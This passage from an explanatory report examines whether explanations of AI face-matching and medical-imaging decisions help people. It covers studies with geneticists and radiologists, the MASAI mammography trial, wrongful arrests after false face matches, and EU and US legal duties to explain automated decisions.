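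One of VerLM's training texts explains why two photographs show the same woman and lists "the level of detail regarding facial hair" as the minor difference between them. This appears to be a difference between the two written descriptions, not between the faces. Hannan and colleagues scored VerLM by how closely its wording resembled such texts, and left tests of faithfulness to future work. A high score means that VerLM's explanations are worded like those of its teacher model, which never had access to the face network.

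*Found in Translation* (2025) describes a more promising method. Software first measures how much each area of the face, such as the nose or mouth, contributed to the matcher's similarity score. A small language model then turns the score and a table of these contributions into sentences. If the table shows that the mouth lowered the score, a reader can check whether the text matches. The text can't be more faithful to the matcher than the table is, but researchers can test the table by covering the mouth and running the matcher again.

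The same model can also compare the faces and write the explanation. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues asked four open models to give a similarity score and a justification for 200,000 pairs of face images from LFW in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026). In the output format shown in the paper, the score comes before the justification, so the justification could not have influenced it.

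The explanations were still sometimes useful. When two models wrongly rejected a genuine pair, their explanations mentioned a difference in gender. The first photograph also contained a second face, so a reader could guess that the models had compared the wrong person. In another case, Google's Gemma 4 wrongly matched two different people with a score of 0.92 and wrote that their eyes, nose and mouth were nearly identical. The researchers still judged this explanation specific and well grounded in the image. Two people can have similar noses, and an accurate list of similarities doesn't show how many other people share them.

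Estrada-Real and colleagues also gave one model's written justifications to another as evidence, but the justifications added almost nothing useful to the images and scores. Gemma's equal error rate (the error rate when false matches and false non-matches are equally common) was 1.08% with the photographs and two other models' scores, and 1.06% when the justifications were added. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the justifications raised the share of genuine pairs Gemma rejected from 6.5% to 7.2%.

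### Diagnosing genetic syndromes from face photographs

The closest thing to a trial with professionals comes from medicine. Some genetic conditions change the face in recognisable ways, so geneticists use photographs to decide which conditions to test for. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort faces into five syndromes or "unaffected". This is classification rather than matching, so the usual attribution methods apply, but the experts still had to judge faces.

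Thirty-one medical geneticists each diagnosed 18 photographs, first alone and then with the network's help. Eighteen geneticists saw only the network's probabilities, while the other 13 also saw a saliency map and a chart of how much the eyes, nose and mouth contributed to its prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network was right on 12 and wrong on six.

| Average change after seeing the AI | Probabilities only | With maps and chart |
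|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs (points) | +5.6 | +3.1 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (points) | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (points) | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| Confidence when the AI was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Overall, with the probabilities, each geneticist made about one more correct diagnosis out of 18, and adding explanations brought no further improvement. When the network was wrong, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points in both groups. In these cases, the geneticists who saw explanations became slightly less confident on a five-point scale, though the groups were too small to establish the difference in confidence. The researchers suggest that explanations made the geneticists more critical, but the geneticists still accepted wrong answers.

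One photograph was of a child with Kabuki syndrome, but the network gave an 89.5% probability to a different condition. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which can look distinctive in Kabuki syndrome. Geneticists with the map were less confident in the wrong answer than those without it, but their accuracy fell further. An expert on the team thought many clinicians might not know about this sign.

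The geneticists liked the probabilities but disliked the explanations. On a scale from −2 to +2, those who saw both rated the probabilities at 0.54, the maps at −0.44 and the chart at −0.55. Over a third gave the maps the lowest rating. Sümer and colleagues note that earlier studies also found saliency maps hard to interpret and mentally demanding. A map showing only that the eyes mattered may also be too vague for specialists in faces, who have precise terms for features such as the slant of the eyelids or the shape of the nasal bridge. The researchers suggest that a concept bottleneck model might suit them better.

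### What a trial with face examiners would need

None of these experiments tested trained face examiners, whose job is to decide whether a proposed match is right. Rodrigues and colleagues recruited non-experts, and the studies of written explanations mostly evaluated the text without having anyone use it to make a decision. The geneticists are experts, but not in face matching. Examiners might use a map better than the public because they already compare faces feature by feature, but they might also dismiss it, as many of the geneticists did.

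A useful trial would give examiners pairs of faces that a real matcher had accepted, including false matches from searches of a large gallery. These false matches are harder to spot than random pairs of strangers because the search picks out the people who look most like the person being searched for. The trial would need the same conditions as a good trial with clinicians: no AI, the score alone, and the score with a map or a written explanation. A control group could see maps from unrelated pairs. The main result should be how many false matches each group accepts, since police have arrested innocent people after someone accepted a false match.

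## Hospital use, police use and legal duties to explain

Hospitals and police forces use AI vision systems every day, usually without knowing which visual features the systems rely on. A radiologist can at least check an alert against the scan, but a police officer who compares a suspect with a lookalike by eye may just confirm the system's mistake.

### Radiologists and a brain-bleed detector

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists at a US practice that reads scans remotely. The radiologists used CINA, a tool cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that detects bleeding inside the skull and overlays its results on the CT scan. About half of them (50.8%) said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, but only two (3.1%) said they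 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

An AI tool can prompt doctors to take a second look even if they trust it only when it agrees with them. Of the doctors, 35.4% thought it lowered their risk of overlooking a subtle bleed on a busy shift. Only 6.2% said they examined a scan less thoroughly after the AI found nothing, though people may not notice or admit doing this.

False alarms were the main complaint. Only 18.5% of the radiologists found them infrequent enough to be acceptable, and 33.8% said the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. In written comments, radiologists blamed them on calcium deposits and image artefacts, and some said the results arrived too late to be useful. A few wanted the tool to show more precisely where a bleed was. None of the nine themes the researchers found in the comments was about how the network reached its answers. Del Gaizo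 and colleagues still consider interpretability important, but their survey had no questions about it.

The share of alerts that are false depends on how many patients have the condition, as well as on the software. Suppose a detector finds 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of scans without one. If 20% of patients have a bleed, 1,000 scans produce 180 correct alerts and 40 false ones. If only 2% have one, the same detector produces 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones. A hospital can measure its share of false alerts by counting correct and false alerts for a few weeks, but a heatmap on each scan would not reveal it.

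*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, measured what radiologists did with a different brain-bleed tool, made by Aidoc. It covered 9,954 head CT examinations at one US centre in 2021. Radiologists read the first 3,716 without AI and the other 6,238 with pop-up alerts.

| | Without AI | With AI |
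|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Average time to report a bleed | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

Only the drop in specificity was statistically significant. It amounts to about five extra false alarms per 1,000 patients without a bleed. The two groups of scans came from different months, so something other than the AI could have caused the drop.

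These radiologists specialised in neuroradiology or emergency imaging. Without AI they missed only about ten of 735 bleeds, so even a perfect explanation could not have improved their accuracy much. Readers in the National Health Service trial of head CT scans missed far more abnormalities without AI, so they had more room for improvement. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its own radiologists are before it can predict whether an AI will help them.

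### A screening trial that measured outcomes

The best evidence for trusting a medical imaging AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual system, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination. It also highlighted suspicious findings (The ASCO Post, *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity*).

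The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next scheduled round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result just met that standard, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

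Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Earlier analyses had found 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

This is close to the evidence London asks for, since the trial compared the AI with standard care and followed patients long enough to count missed cancers. A Swedish clinic could reasonably rely on the system without knowing which features of a mammogram raise its score. The trial did not test whether the highlighting helped, because no group had the AI's risk scores without its marks. It also did not show how the system would perform in another country or after a change of scanner, so a clinic elsewhere would still have to monitor its own results.

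### How a false match became an arrest

Police forces have no comparable trial to rely on. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026) counted 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false face match. One was Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida. Police arrested him in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

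The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) gives Dillon's account of how this happened. It contains his lawyers' allegations, some based on their beliefs rather than on documents they have seen.

A police officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen playing the restaurant's surveillance video. The suspect's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe the police used these photographs for the facial recognition search, although the investigating officer had the footage.

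A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched a statewide system that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. He reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The lawyers believe he did not give the number of other candidates the system had returned or their scores.

The police put Dillon's photograph in a lineup of six and showed it to the restaurant's manager. She had seen the suspect that night but had been busy with her work. More than two months later, she picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure.

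The manager had also said that the suspect was a regular customer, which was hardly possible for Dillon, who lived 300 miles away. A check of licence plate cameras had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the crime or the days on either side. Dillon had told the officer by phone that he had never visited the town and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the officer left the camera check and the phone call out of the warrant application.

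The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the culprit. That probability depends on how many other people in the database look similar and on whether the culprit is in it. Even at a false match rate of one in a million comparisons, a search through 38.5 million images would produce about 38 false matches. An officer who saw the full candidate list and the system's error rate on blurred and shadowed faces would have had much less reason to treat Dillon as the culprit.

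An explanation seems less likely to have helped. A heatmap might have shown that the match depended on a shadow, but anyone could see that the face was in shadow. A map of dissimilar regions might have marked the forehead, where Dillon had a scar, if the photographs were clear enough to show it. But Dillon had already mentioned the scar, and the officer could look for it without knowing anything about the network.

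The explanation could also have made matters worse by making the match seem more credible. In tests on pairs of faces, maps highlighted the eyes and nose for false matches as well as true ones.

### Lineups that repeat the error

A face search selects people who look like the culprit, so a lineup that follows it is not an independent check. The other photographs in the lineup show people who look like the selected person, and they usually resemble the culprit less. If the selected person is innocent, a witness who remembers the culprit's face well can therefore easily pick them by mistake.

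Suppose a witness at a lineup would pick the real culprit 80% of the time, an innocent lookalike found by a face search 60% of the time, and an innocent person suspected for another reason 10% of the time. Before the lineup, the police think there is a 10% chance that their suspect is guilty. A positive identification raises that chance to 47% if they found the suspect without a face search, but only to 13% if they found the suspect through one.

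Dillon's lawyers say that witnesses picked the wrong person from a lineup in more than half of the 15 known cases. One involved Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023. After a carjacking, they had run a face search on video from a petrol station, then shown the victim a lineup, from which the victim picked an old photograph of Woodruff.

Woodruff sued, but Judge Levy ruled in favour of the detective in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Levy, 2025). According to Michigan Public (2025), Levy called the arrest troubling but said that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The detective had not been immediately aware of any evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out.

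Another federal judge took a different view in a Kentucky case. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. The judge also thought the detective probably would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully described how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing.

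The two rulings came at different stages. The Kentucky judge was deciding whether Osorio's claims could go ahead, while Levy had evidence from both sides. The lineup is another important difference between the cases. If courts treat a lineup identification as corroboration, the police can satisfy the Kentucky rule with a witness who has only repeated the software's mistake.

Detroit agreed to a stricter rule in 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested for shoplifting. The city paid him $300,000. According to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, officers may not arrest anyone on a face match alone, or put a matched person in a lineup without other reliable evidence linking them to the crime. The police must also train officers in the technology's risks and audit every case since 2017 in which they used a face match to get a warrant.

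Florence's police policy already treated face matches only as leads, according to Osorio's complaint. Jacksonville Beach's policy did too, but Dillon's lawyers say it didn't tell officers specifically how to check them. A rule like Detroit's is easier to enforce because a supervisor or judge can ask what other evidence police had before the lineup.

A judge can ask about a face search only if the police reveal that they ran one. In Ohio, police investigating a murder obtained a warrant to search the home of a man named Tolbert without mentioning the face search that had led them to him. They found a gun that they said was the murder weapon. The trial judge excluded the evidence because of the omission, and prosecutors appealed, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*.

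### What the defence may learn about a face search

A defendant might want to know how the system works in general, why it produced this match, or how often it is wrong. The source code would not be enough to answer any of these questions well, because a face network's learned weights mostly determine how it analyzes a face.

The leading US ruling on this is *State v. Arteaga*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in June 2023. Police investigating an armed robbery sent surveillance footage to the New York Police Department, where an analyst made a still image, ran a face search and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him from photographs. The trial judge refused his lawyers' request for information about the search. The appeals court reversed that decision because the information bore directly on the technology's reliability, and because Arteaga could not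 show it would help him until he had seen it.

The request covered the software's name, its source code and the facial measurements it used, which concern the system in general. It also covered material on how the police arrived at this particular match: the original and edited photographs, the other candidates and their scores, and the analyst's report and qualifications. The lawyers also asked for error rates and the software's results in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory.

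The search records would probably be the most useful to a defendant, who could use both them and the test results without a heatmap. If Arteaga had ranked fifth on the list, his lawyers could ask why the police had not investigated the four people above him. If the analyst had edited the photograph, an expert could rerun the search with the original. The test results would help a jury decide how much weight to give a match, if the tests used images as poor as the surveillance footage.

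The ruling applies only in New Jersey. In Florida, Willie Allen Lynch argued that a face search had wrongly identified him as the man in a 2015 drug sale. An analyst had sent the police Lynch's photograph even though the system gave the match a low score. According to Dillon's lawyers, the courts denied Lynch the information he needed to challenge the search.

### Accuracy or explanation

In *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator* (2020), Diprose, Buist and colleagues asked 170 doctors in New Zealand about a hypothetical risk calculator. The doctors preferred outputs with an explanation 88% of the time, but they didn't have to accept a less accurate calculator to get one.

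For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) organised two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public who spent five days hearing and discussing evidence. For each of four uses, jurors chose among AI systems that were more accurate or easier to explain. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanation at least as highly as accuracy.

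This difference makes sense because a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly, while a person accused of a crime also needs a way to answer the accusation. Jurors who favoured explanation also thought it would help people learn from decisions and find bias in a system. However, the juries did not consider face matching, and 36 people are too few to represent a country.

A larger body of survey evidence also suggests that people prioritize accuracy. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) found in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* that people wanted explanations most when the stakes were high, but would still give them up for greater accuracy. Priorities differed in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a Danish survey by Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021).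 Respondents choosing between imaginary hospitals cared most about a doctor having final responsibility for the decision, followed by explanation and then tests for discrimination.

Respondents' answers depend on how researchers describe the choice. They may see little value in a slightly more accurate system, and they may assume that an explanation will help a doctor catch errors. The trials with clinicians give little support for that assumption. A fairer question would tell respondents how often doctors corrected the AI with and without explanations.

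### European duties

The EU's AI Act requires information about a system and its test results, but gives only some people a right to an explanation of a decision. Its main duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include most AI in medical devices that need outside approval, and face recognition that identifies people at a distance. Software that only confirms a person is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate, does not count as remote identification.

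Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help explain an output, but the article does not require every imaging system to produce a heatmap.

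Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, and override it. For remote face identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities when it would be disproportionate.

The rule's two reviewers offer less protection than two independent checks would, because reviewers who see the same lookalike will tend to make the same mistake. Dillon's lawyers cite an average error rate of about 30% for professional examiners in simulated searches. If each reviewer independently accepted 30% of false matches, both would accept 9%, and shared mistakes would raise that figure. For searches of recorded images, the Act also bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the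 system's output.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right covers uses listed in Annex III, including remote face identification, but is subject to exceptions in other laws. Most diagnostic imaging systems are high-risk because they are medical devices, not because they are listed in Annex III, so Article 86 usually gives patients no right to an explanation.

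The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same classification of systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

EU data protection law already provides a right to information about some automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result.

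Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient. Such a counterfactual explanation works well for a credit score, where someone might learn that a higher income would have led to a contract. For a face match, the equivalent might be that the score would have fallen below the threshold without the shadow across the jaw. Someone could test that claim by editing the photograph and running the matcher again.

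A company cannot avoid the duty to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, but a radiologist normally makes the diagnosis. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can count as the decision if another company relies heavily on it. It is unclear whether this would cover a doctor who almost always follows an AI. Police searches fall under a separate EU directive, so the 2025 ruling does not directly govern them.

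### US rules for imaging software

A 2016 US statute exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so adding a heatmap to a chest radiograph classifier would not exempt it. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the exclusion remains because it is in the statute.

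An FDA regulation covers imaging software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans. It requires the manufacturer to describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations to the agency. The manufacturer must also test the software's performance and summarise the tests in the labelling, including results for different kinds of lesions and scanners where relevant. The regulation does not require the software to explain why it flagged a particular patient.

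*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), non-binding guidance from the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts, recommends telling users about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". A draft FDA guideline from January 2025, also non-binding, suggests presenting this information in a model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how well it works. A hospital could use the card to check whether the manufacturer tested the software on scanners and patients like its own, but it would still have to count the false alarms after installation.
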